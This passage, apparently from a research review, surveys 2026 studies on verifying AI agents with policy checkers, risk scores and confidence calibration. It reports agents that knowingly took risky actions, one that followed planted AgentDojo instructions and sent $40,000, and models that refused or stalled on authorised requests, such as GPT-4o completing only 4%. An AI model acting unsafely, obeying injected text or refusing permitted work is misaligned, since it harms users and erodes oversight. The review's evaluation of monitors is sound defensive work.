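The small retail losses with compiled rules could be due to chance. The benchmark also gave credit to runs that broke rules, so its scores did not show that the share of retail runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%.

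Much of the airline gain comes from refusing forbidden requests. With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused correctly in every run of the 24 forbidden-request tasks. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 75% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 96%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four runs on only five of the 26 tasks that required a change, with or without the verifier. In another test by Yu and colleagues, compiled rules raised Llama-3.3-70B's airline success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 database-changing calls in 250 runs. An agent that changed nothing could pass up to 48% of the airline tasks. A company whose customers seldom make forbidden requests can therefore expect a smaller gain.

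Yu and colleagues also compared their compiled rules with their own version of a dialogue-reading verifier. Success rates did not differ significantly, but the verifier made 347 model calls over 250 runs and lengthened the average run by 74%. The compiled rules took a few microseconds per decision.

### What a flag and a pass are worth

A model that judges compliance can flag so much that its flags are almost uninformative. In *PROBE* (October 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues trained models to play customers who provoke a simulated flight-booking agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B, into violating its policies. Code checked 16 of the agent's 20 policies. A model judge helped check the other four, which required the agent to mention premium options, suggest round trips, get confirmation before changes, and keep internal pricing private.

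Two of the researchers labelled 208 of these cases by hand and disagreed on only one. Of the remaining 207, the judge flagged 159 (77%) as violations and the researchers flagged 42 (20%). The judge had 121 false positives and 4 false negatives. The table shows the reliability of its verdicts alongside that of PolicyGuard's verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | PROBE judge, 207 cases | PolicyGuard, 315 calls |
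|---|---|---|
| Labelled violations flagged | 38 of 42 (90%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Other cases flagged | 121 of 165 (73%) | 164 of 296 (55%) |
| A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| A pass multiplies the odds of a violation by | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a violation before the verdict | 20% | 6.0% |
| Chance after a flag | 24% | 9.9% |
| Chance after a pass | 8% | 0.8% |

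A flag from the PROBE judge barely changes the odds of a violation, because the judge flags compliant cases almost as often as violations. A pass cuts the odds by nearly two thirds, although that estimate rests on only four missed violations. The judge agreed with the researchers 40% of the time, compared with 80% for a judge that never flagged anything.

The judge gave the same label more than 90% of the time when Mishra and colleagues repeated the question, but none of the confirmation violations it flagged in the labelled sample was real. The confirmation rule applies only when the agent changes something, which this agent hardly ever did. During training, one of the simulated customers learned to exploit the error, and the number of confirmation violations the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302. A simple program that looked for changes made without confirmation found none.

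The PolicyGuard column looks better, but its labels are less trustworthy. Kang and colleagues labeled calls by task, counting every call in a forbidden-request task as a violation and every call in the other tasks as compliant, and they warn that neither assumption always holds. If a customer is entitled to a new booking but the agent tries to make it before the customer has agreed, blocking the call is correct, yet the table counts it as a false alarm. The 55% therefore probably overstates how often the verifier blocks compliant calls, and the 1.71 probably understates how strongly a block indicates a violation.

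Some of the blocks were certainly mistakes. In one, a customer answered "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" and told the agent to go ahead, but the verifier blocked the call because the reply was not simply the word "yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro completed this task in all four runs without PolicyGuard, but in only one run with it. The only missed violation in the table was a booking on a flight that didn't exist. The verifier accepted the agent's claim that the flight existed, and the booking tool then rejected the call.

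### Which rules a program can decide

A program can decide whether an action follows a rule if a fixed procedure, applied to recorded facts, always gives the answer. One such rule is "The refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card on file." The rule "Offer a refund if the customer's complaint is reasonable" requires someone to judge what is reasonable. Many rules combine parts a program can decide with parts that need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment.

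Kang and colleagues sorted the airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup, so a checker given only the proposed call cannot test them. By their labels, however, 10 of the 29 need only a lookup, which a checker with database access can do. Such a checker could therefore test 24 of the 43 requirements, while the other 19 depend at least partly on what someone said.

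Even a rule that looks mechanical can require interpretation. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" is enough when the agent lists three changes. Yu and colleagues assumed that each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the violation rate without a gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 13.6% in the retail tasks. The gate reduces violations under either interpretation, but the gain in violation-free retail success almost disappears under the looser one.

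A program can also apply a misreading of the policy consistently. The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows a change of cabin. NOMOS's compiled rule blocked both. The hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so they matched all 228 of the compiled rules' airline refusals in a replay of old runs. Formal proof doesn't solve this problem. In one version of *interwhen*, a computer-checked proof shows that the code matches a formal statement of the rule, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the policy.

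Language models are unreliable at deciding which rules should go to a program and which to a judge. Rhodes gave four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) 832 separate conditions and asked whether a fixed procedure could settle each one. He measured agreement between each pair of models with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance. GPT-4o classified 41 of these 231 conditions as ones a program could settle, and Llama classified 145 that way.

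Which model is the most cautious depends on the text, so picking one model for its caution is not a reliable fix. GPT-4o was the most cautious on regulations but the least cautious on an AI agent's operating rules, where it assigned 71% of the conditions that needed judgment to a program. All four models tended to make this mistake on the agent's rules, perhaps because the rules name database fields such as "customer consent logged" and so look easy to check. When all four agreed that a program would do, they were right 97% of the time on regulations but 83% of the time on the agent's rules. Wrongly assigning a condition to a program is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, because the condition then never reaches a judge or a person.

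These results are limited because a language model supplied most of the reference labels, the agent's rules included only 24 conditions that needed judgment, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024. However, the models disagreed about as much on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted, and a newer reasoning model assigned an even larger share of judgment conditions to programs (41% on regulations and 92% on the agent's rules). More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often but lowered their accuracy.

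Rhodes therefore proposes testing the program instead of relying on a model's judgment of the rule. All the models must first agree that a program can settle the condition. A model then writes the program, and the system accepts the program only if it reads facts the agent cannot alter, changes its answer when those facts change, and keeps its answer when only the wording changes. For the refund rule, the program should read the shop's payment record rather than the agent's summary of it, and swapping the gift card for a credit card in that record should change the verdict. This rejects most of the conditions the models wrongly accept, but it also leaves fewer conditions for programs to handle.

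### An allowed action can still be wrong

A policy usually allows much more than the customer wants. If the customer had asked to exchange the tablet, a refund to the right gift card would satisfy the rule on payment methods and still be a mistake. In Yu and colleagues' airline runs with compiled rules, Gemma-4-26B failed 131 of 250 runs, but only three calls in all of them violated the independent rules. So at least 128 of the failed runs made no database change that broke those rules.

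The same gap appeared in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Yu and colleagues wrote a banking policy that allows payments only to people the user has named or already paid, and compiled it into rules. The rules blocked every attempted payment to the attacker's account. But in 11 of 140 runs, Llama-3.3-70B followed the planted instructions and sent money to someone in the user's payment history, which the policy allows. In one of these runs, the agent sent $40,000 in four payments, though the user had only asked a question. A rule requiring the user to have requested each payment might have stopped these payments, but Yu and colleagues haven't tested one.

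## Benchmark tests of risk scores, and whether risk predicts error

Even if a policy verifier approves the $990 refund, the shop may want a person to review it because a mistake would be expensive. A risk score estimates how much harm a request or action could do, and developers use it to decide when an agent should stop or ask for approval. It is less clear whether risk scores also predict mistakes, because most risk benchmarks have labels for harm rather than error.

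### What goes into a risk score

A developer can score the request, the tool, the effects of the action or the whole plan.

An intent classifier reads the request and estimates whether the user wants something harmful. This estimate matters most when harmful and harmless versions of a task use the same tools. For example, an agent would need the same payment function to serve a customer who returned a tablet and a thief using someone else's order number.

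Scoring by tool is simpler. *AgentTrust* gives each type of action a fixed starting risk level, such as "none" for reading a file and "medium" for using a credential. The level can rise if the action matches any of 42 text patterns or 170 rules.

An action's effects also depend on its context. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that change the risk: how harmful the direct output is, how many people or systems the action affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can intercept the action, and whether anyone can undo it. The $990 refund affects only one customer, but it is hard to undo.

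A score for the whole plan can catch steps that look harmless on their own. Reading a customer file is routine, and so is sending data to an outside address, but a plan that does both may be leaking the file.

### NEXUS: a score for the whole plan

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. Its risk score uses nine features: the number of steps, the numbers of file, database and network steps, the estimated cost, the number of tool categories, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these features into the probability that the plan is unsafe, not the probability that the agent has made a mistake.

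The data are 428 synthetic plans generated from nine templates. Hossain and colleagues used 300 for training and set aside 60 of those for Platt scaling, which corrects raw scores with an S-shaped curve. On the 128 test plans, scaling cut the ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041.

The paper also reports 63 validation plans, but 300 and 128 already add up to 428, so the validation plans must overlap with one of the other sets. The calibration and detection results also can't describe the same scores on the same plans. With a threshold of 0.70, the score alone caught only 38% of the 103 unsafe test plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so each adds more than 0.09 to the total squared error. Those errors alone put the Brier score above 0.045, higher than the reported 0.041.

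The full system flags plans mainly by fixed rules. It blocks a plan with two critical violations. If there is one critical violation, it blocks the plan when the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. Less serious violations lead to confirmation or revision, and a plan with no violations still needs confirmation if its score is at least 0.70. Adding the score to the rules didn't change which test plans the system flagged. It moved 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", all correctly, and raised the share of plans that got the correct response, out of four possible, from 37% to 64%.

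The system did much worse on plans that didn't resemble its templates. On the synthetic test set, it stopped or questioned one of 25 harmless plans. On a second set, which Hossain and colleagues wrote without using the rules' vocabulary, it stopped or questioned 16 of 35.

It barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs the two and often requires the same tools for both. Its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 70% of the harmful cases and 68% of the harmless ones. This is unsurprising, since the system was given the list of tools but not the request, which is why a plan-level score can't replace an intent classifier.

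### AgentTrust: a test written by the system's developer

*AgentTrust* checks one proposed action at a time, such as a shell command, and returns a verdict (allow, warn, block or review) and one of five risk levels. Its developer wrote and labelled 300 scenarios to test it. The verdict was right in 97.0% of them and the risk level in 75.7%. The test used four rules that match invented web addresses in the benchmark, such as evil.com. The normal product doesn't use these rules, and without them the figures are 95.0% and 73.7%.

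The risk level is harder to get right than the verdict because there are more levels than verdicts. About 35 of the 73 errors confused "high" with "critical", and the system would usually block the action either way. But this confusion could matter a lot if a shop uses the level to estimate the cost of a mistake, which the cost threshold requires.

The 300 scenarios also guided the system's development. An early version with 22 rules gets 44% of the verdicts right, and the next, with 68 rules, gets 94%. This mostly shows that a developer can write rules to fit a known set of cases. A second set of 630 scenarios is broader, but the developer added rules after seeing which of them the system missed. The developer doesn't present the resulting 96.7% as a test on unseen cases.

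In-house tests can still show which parts of a system matter. When the developer switched off the component that decodes disguised shell commands, the share of dangerous actions the system missed in the larger set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. But a shop can't learn from such tests how often the system will be wrong about the shop's own requests.

### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

One might hope that a model able to recognise a dangerous action would also avoid it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 recorded runs in which an agent had done something risky, using tools simulated by a language model. Each run supplied three tests:

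- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short summary, such as "the agent deleted the files without verifying their importance", and answers whether the action is risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the actual run and answers the same question.
- **Execution:** the model takes over the run just before the risky action and chooses what to do next. It passes only if a model judge gives it the top safety score.

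The table shows the pass rates for four of the models. The last two columns show results from repeats of the execution test, first with safety instructions in the prompt and then with a second copy of the model checking each proposed action.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety prompt | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
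| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The design exaggerates the gap somewhat. Every case is risky, so a model that always answers "risky" would score 100% on the first two tests, and nobody measured false alarms. The execution rates don't reflect ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which some agent had already acted riskily. But these limitations don't easily explain the last column, where the same model avoided many more risky actions when a separate copy of it had to criticise each one first.

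These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Shang and colleagues ran the closest test to a repeat on newer models, published in September 2026. They cut off recorded runs at a decision point, varied the risk, and had 20 models produce the next thought and action. In about half of the 1,249 cases, the agent could safely do what the user asked. In the rest, any way of doing it would cause the harm, so the agent had to stop, ask or suggest something else.

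In these no-safe-path cases, the five frontier models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted unsafely 27% to 40% of the time. In 10% to 17% of all these cases, the model raised the risk in its reasoning and then acted unsafely. The models acted unsafely in about 13% to 22% of the cases where they had raised the risk, compared with 64% to 77% of those where they showed no sign of noticing it.

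The gap persists in newer models but looks much smaller than in the 2025 study, and recognising a risk is clearly associated with acting more safely. The two studies used different cases and pass marks, so the difference between their results isn't a reliable measure of progress. The labels are also noisy, since a panel of model judges agreed with people on only 66 of 84 safety labels.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three open-weight models for an explanation. They gave each model 60 cases in which a tool call was possible but against the rules. In 16 cases, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still rated it as the most likely next action. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 35 cases and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

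A simple classifier could still detect from the models' internal activations, at the moment of choosing an action, whether the rule allowed the call. But when Chen and colleagues altered the activations to push the model's judgment toward "block", its preference among actions moved only 1% to 4% as much as it did under a change aimed directly at the action. Adding the word "block" to the prompt shifted the preference strongly. This may be why an outside verifier helps, since its criticism reaches the agent as text. The small effect of altering the judgment also means that an agent's own risk assessment is weak evidence of what it will do next.

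### Do risky requests fail more often?

Testing whether risk predicts error requires comparing the risk of each request with whether the agent got it right. Little published data makes this comparison, and no benchmark discussed here makes it for medical, legal or financial requests. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) has a suitable design because it rates each task by how serious it would be to act on the wrong person, file or record, so an evaluator can compare error rates across levels.

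Related results are mixed. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of workplace agents, recorded 4,461 unsafe runs. In 818 of them, the delivered result gave no evidence of unsafe behaviour, and 810 of those still completed the task. This shows that agents can behave unsafely and still complete the task, although it concerns unsafe behaviour rather than risky requests. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that robot-control agents completed fewer tasks when risk conditions were added, although their compliance with safety requirements generally fell further.

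Shang and colleagues' data include 408 matched pairs of cases with the same underlying goal. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 1.7% of the cases with a safe path and 35.4% of those without one. Risk predicts error here, but mainly because the right response changes from doing what the user asked to not doing it. More serious harm was not associated with more errors. Across the models compared, the average rate of unsafe actions was 60% in cases that varied oversight and 57% in those that varied scale, but 38% in those that varied how harmful the output was.

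*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tests personnel and server-management agents on 120 hazardous requests, each missing some information, confirmation or permission that the action needs, and on 24 authorised versions that supply what was missing. An agent should stop the hazardous requests and proceed with the authorised ones. Each table cell gives the share of hazardous requests that the agent failed to stop, followed by the share of authorised requests that it failed to complete.

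| Model | No safeguard | Safety instructions in prompt | Checks before each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49%, 8% | 37%, 17% | 13%, 25% |
| GPT-4o | 47%, 21% | 17%, 96% | 10%, 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32%, 29% | 23%, 21% | 10%, 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26%, 46% | 23%, 33% | 12%, 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20%, 54% | 18%, 38% | 9%, 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38%, 71% | 24%, 92% | 10%, 21% |
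| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31%, 75% | 24%, 96% | 9%, 25% |

Without safeguards, Llama 3.1 8B failed six times as often on hazardous requests as on authorised ones. Both Claude models and both Gemini models failed more often on authorised requests, because they often refused or hesitated when they had permission. A "hazardous" label would therefore predict failure for one model and success for another. There were only 24 authorised requests, so each one changes a model's failure rate on them by about four percentage points, but the largest differences are far too big for that to explain.

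"Hazardous" here means that something is missing, not that the stakes are high, so even this experiment doesn't show whether expensive requests fail more often. A shop would have to check its own records for each agent it uses.

### Who decides what is high-risk

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that each tool should have a written policy that specifies which actions are high-impact, so that this doesn't depend on how the model interprets the request. A model can misclassify what is sensitive, and a user or attacker can manipulate it into classifying a risky action as routine. Which actions count as high-impact is also often a legal or business decision.

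One of Shang and colleagues' cases supports this. A user asks an agent to send a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers to a marketing agency. When the user was available to answer questions, eight of nine models held back or checked first. In another version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and then becomes unavailable. All nine models sent the file, and all except Claude Sonnet 4.6 now treated the data as routine. The user had arguably given permission, but a policy requiring separate approval for sending personal data outside the company would settle whether the agent may send it, without relying on the user's description of the file.

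Policies for each tool have their own problems. The same payment function sends both $5 and $990, so the policy has to depend on the amount as well as the tool. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also acknowledge that annotating hundreds of tools takes people with both expertise and authority. And a tool policy can't detect harmful requests that use only ordinary tools, which are the requests NEXUS failed on.

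False alarms can prevent an agent from completing harmless requests. Safety instructions in the prompt made GPT-4o stop more hazardous requests, but the share of authorised requests it completed fell from 79% to 4%. The runtime checks test whether required information is present, whether the agent can confirm the current state, and whether a separate model finds that the user has approved the action. They stopped more hazardous requests than the safety instructions did and allowed more authorised ones to be completed, but still left 8% to 25% of authorised requests unfinished.

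*AgentTrust* shows the same trade-off. On its 300 scenarios, the rules alone missed 5.4% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the harmless ones. Adding DeepSeek-V3 as a second judge cut the misses to 0.8% but raised the false alarms to 9.0%. If one action in a hundred were dangerous and the rest harmless, roughly three in ten alarms would be right with the rules alone, and one in ten with the second judge. A company protecting its production database might accept nine false alarms for every real one, but a developer who has to dismiss them may stop reading the alarms.

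### One number or two

Some systems combine risk and uncertainty into one decision. *DreamGuard* (2026) passes, holds or blocks an action, and "hold" covers both weak evidence and risk that has built up over the run. Combining the two is simple, and it makes sense if the agent should respond to both in the same way, such as by waiting for a person. If risk can only lower the combined score, this approach also errs toward caution, which is reassuring when there is too little data to estimate either risk or uncertainty well.

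Two cases with the same combined score can call for different decisions. Suppose a system multiplies the probability of being right by one minus a risk score. A $990 refund with a 0.97 chance of being right and a risk of 0.5 then scores about 0.49, as does an $8 credit with a 0.49 chance of being right and a risk of 0.01. If a review costs $5, the shop should review the refund, which would otherwise lose about $30 on average, and let the credit through, which would lose about $4. A threshold on the combined score can't separate the two cases because it treats equal scores the same way.

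A reviewer also needs to know why a case was sent to them. AWS's guidance page for developers, *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, treats the agent's confidence and a grounding score as useful when the reviewer has to judge whether a recommendation is correct. When the reviewer has to decide whether to allow a high-risk action, AWS recommends independent signals, such as policy checks, unusual behaviour and signs of manipulation, because the agent wouldn't have proposed the action if it thought the action was wrong. This is slightly overstated, since agents' stated confidence did help to rank runs in some of the tests above, but it is a good reason not to let that confidence cancel out a warning.

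*AgentTrust* assigns fixed "confidence" values, from 0.60 for an action with no warning signs to 0.97 for one that completes a known attack sequence. These values represent the strength of the evidence for *AgentTrust*'s verdict. They are highest when the agent's action looks most dangerous, so reading them as confidence in the agent would reverse their meaning.

There is a stronger case for keeping the probability of an error separate from its cost and combining them only when deciding what to do, as the cost threshold does. This takes more work, and the shop still has to estimate both. But it can check the probability of error against what later happened to its refunds. If it records only a combined score, it can't tell whether large refunds go wrong more often or just cost more when they do.

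## Head-to-head comparisons over whole agent runs

A shop that keeps the probability of an error separate from its cost still needs a good way to estimate that probability. Several 2026 studies compare estimation methods by applying them to complete agent runs and checking the estimates against the outcomes. Most use coding or research tasks, where tests or reference answers determine whether the agent succeeded.

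### Asking the model that did the work

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues had three models each attempt the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which usually require edits to several files. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. It gave its estimate before the attempt in one condition and after reviewing the finished patch (the proposed code change) in another. In a third, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. Each cell in the table gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

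| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.77, 0.53 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.53, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.38, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.55 | 0.24, 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro's predictions averaged 99% before the attempt and 77% in the ordinary review after it. Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models, but those predictions were still 20 to 40 percentage points too high on average, with Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Always predicting each model's overall success rate would have done better, scoring 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

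One failed patch to the OpenLibrary website shows how looking for bugs can help. The patch added a missing field to a list. The ordinary reviewer thought the new line matched the ones around it and put its confidence in the patch at 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the field through the code, found that a later function would drop it, and put its confidence at 25%.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, looking for bugs lowered the estimates almost as much on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). Correcting its ordinary estimates with Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it looked for bugs. The other two models' estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

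Confidence estimates made after reviewing the finished patch ranked tasks no better than estimates made from the issue and the existing code before the attempt. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. Surprisingly, seeing the patch didn't clearly help, though the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that it made the estimates worse.

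### Splitting "the task succeeded" into claims

King and colleagues' method, Confidence Reasoning Graphs, breaks the judgment of a whole run into smaller judgments, so the reviewer doesn't have to weigh everything at once to give one number. It uses a single finished run and requires no reruns, token probabilities or labelled examples.

Suppose an agent has to fix a function that should average a list but skips the last number, so it returns 1.5 for 1, 2 and 3.

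1. **Split the claim.** A language model starts from "the agent accomplished its task" and divides it into claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, such as "the reported bug is resolved" and "the change introduced no new defects". It then restates general claims in terms of the task. The first becomes "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once".
2. **Attach evidence.** The model links events in the run to each of the lowest-level claims and marks them as supporting, undermining or unverified. At step 14, the agent ran the repaired function and got the right output, which supports the claim about the loop. At steps 20 to 25, it gave up on the project's test suite because a dependency wouldn't install, which leaves part of the claim unverified.
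3. **Score each claim.** In a separate call for each lowest-level claim, a model reads the evidence and a shortened version of the run, and states the probability that the claim is true.
4. **Multiply.** If the two claims score 0.95 and 0.70, the estimate for the whole task is 0.67.

The multiplication treats the claims as independent once the run is known, an assumption that already caused trouble for products of step scores.

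King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The runs came from the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified, from EnterpriseOps-Gym (workflows in business software such as email and HR systems) and from SkillsBench (long tasks with supplied instructions). Each cell below gives the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC. The last row is for a constant forecast equal to each agent's success rate, calculated from the published rates.

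| Estimator | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8 27B, asked once | 0.18, 0.22, 0.66 | 0.49, 0.47, 0.60 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.65 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, claim graph | 0.09, 0.20, 0.57 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.62 | 0.11, 0.24, 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked once | 0.20, 0.23, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, claim graph | 0.16, 0.23, 0.62 | 0.24, 0.29, 0.67 | 0.22, 0.29, 0.65 |
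| Constant forecast | 0, 0.20, 0.50 | 0, 0.24, 0.50 | 0, 0.25, 0.50 |

The graphs improved calibration a great deal. With Qwen, they didn't improve ranking overall, and they made it worse on SWE-bench Verified. Their Brier scores with Qwen are about the same as the constant forecast's, but the comparison is a little unfair because the constant forecast requires knowing how often the agent succeeds. A team that has just given its agent a new kind of work doesn't know this yet, so a method that comes close to the constant forecast's score without any labelled runs is useful.

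The graphs' advantage over simply asking the model shrinks once labelled runs are available to correct the estimates. King and colleagues also fitted temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction, on separate runs. On EnterpriseOps-Gym it cut the ECE of simply asking Qwen from 0.49 to 0.16, and that of the graphs from 0.13 to 0.07. They also scored the payoff from accepting or rejecting runs, averaged over many levels of risk. On SkillsBench the graphs scored 0.14 and simply asking scored −0.33 before the correction, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 after it. On SWE-bench Verified the correction made the ECE of both methods slightly worse, perhaps because the runs used for fitting came from other tasks.

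An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows that the better calibration comes from scoring claims separately and multiplying the scores. On development runs, this gave an ECE of 0.10. Telling Qwen to think in terms of separate claims but give one number produced an ECE of 0.38, and building the whole graph before asking for one number gave 0.35. The AUROCs were 0.68, 0.73 and 0.61 respectively, so the simplest version, which only told Qwen to think in terms of claims, ranked runs best.

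Multiplying the claim scores also makes a large difference. On identical graphs from EnterpriseOps-Gym, multiplying gave an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.28 for taking the lowest score and 0.51 for averaging. Part of this may be two errors cancelling out, because a product tends to be too low and would offset claim scores that are too high. The results with GPT-5.6 Sol fit this explanation. Three judge models rated its graphs more logically sound than Qwen's, yet its estimates on EnterpriseOps-Gym averaged 0.15 when the agents succeeded 39% of the time.

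In two successful runs, multiplying the claim scores gave too low an estimate. In one, an agent enrolled an employee in health insurance. The claims about the main task scored 0.93 to 0.96 each, for a product of 0.71, and further claims about data integrity and policy lowered the estimate to 0.58. In the other, the agent tried to create a support case with an invalid status, the system rejected it, and the agent corrected the status. The graph recorded the rejected attempt but not the correction, so the policy claim scored 0.10 and the run 0.08. A reviewer could at least trace the 0.08 to a particular step and overrule it, which wouldn't be possible with only a single overall score.

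The improvement in calibration carried over to other agent software. On SWE-bench Verified runs by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, the graphs cut the ECE from 0.19 to 0.05, and their AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.63 for asking once. On runs by Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, they cut the ECE from 0.19 to 0.11, but their AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.64 for asking once. Someone using the graphs' scores to choose which Claude Code runs to review would do little better than picking at random. Each estimate cost $0.04 to $0.07 with Qwen, while the average cost of the runs themselves was $0.15 to $1.06.

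### Learning from past runs

If labelled runs are available, a developer can train an estimator on them. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) propose one such estimator, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. It summarises the probabilities that the agent's model gave to its own tokens as 48 features. These cover how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and overall properties such as the number of steps. A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success.

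The simpler of its two versions, which keeps only the most useful features, had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than verbalized confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its ECE was 0.068 and its AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.121 and 0.655 for verbalized confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they were 0.102 and 0.706, compared with 0.454 and 0.593. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.031 compared with 0.656, but the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.644 compared with 0.614. The Brier score there was 0.09, which suggests that the agent rarely succeeded, so a constant low forecast would probably have scored well too.

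Applying a trained calibrator to a new kind of task can make its probabilities very inaccurate without worsening its ranking of the runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the AUROC was as good as from training on that exam directly, at 0.645, but the ECE was 0.504. Training on more varied data improved calibration. A calibrator trained on seven question sets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that it had not seen, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA. However, it ranked the GAIA runs less well, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686.

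The agents in these tests ran on six models that expose their token probabilities, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Many commercial models don't expose them, which limits where the method can be used.

### Looking for the worst moment

An average over all steps can hide the one step that ruined a run. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore look for the worst moments in a conversation. Each step gets up to four warning scores:

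- how improbable the model found the content words it wrote
- how closely an agent's message repeats one of its recent messages
- how far a tool's output is in meaning from the call that produced it
- how far a customer's reply is in meaning from the agent's last message

The risk of a step is the largest of its weighted scores. The risk of the run combines the average of its riskiest steps with the single highest value:

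run risk = (1 − w) × average of the riskiest steps + w × highest step

Suppose a ten-step refund conversation has nine steps with a risk score of 0.2 and one with 0.9, where the agent ignores the order lookup's result. The average is 0.27, slightly better than for a run with all ten steps at 0.3. If the formula uses the riskiest fifth of the steps and w = 0.4, the first run scores 0.69 and the second 0.30. These are risk scores, not probabilities, so a shop would need to calibrate them before comparing them with a cost threshold.

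Tayebati and colleagues tested the score on τ²-bench with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Its AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.67 and 0.81, and it beat every other method they tried in all nine combinations of model and domain. The AUROC of the agents' self-reported confidence ranged from 0.29 to 0.68. The researchers tuned the score's weights on separate conversations, whereas asking a model for its confidence needs no tuning.

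The paper also presents the score as an early warning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score crossed its alarm threshold in the first fifth of the run for 97% of failed retail runs. But this figure covers only failed runs. A threshold that catches nearly all of them that early probably also flags many successful runs, since the score's AUROC on complete retail runs was only 0.67.

### Borrowing another model's token probabilities

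When an agent's model doesn't expose its token probabilities, a developer can have a second model read the proposed action and use that model's probabilities instead. King and colleagues tested this using the probability of the agent's last action, and their results were close to chance on two of three benchmarks. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) got better results in *Proxy Confidence*, partly because they asked the second model different questions for different kinds of error.

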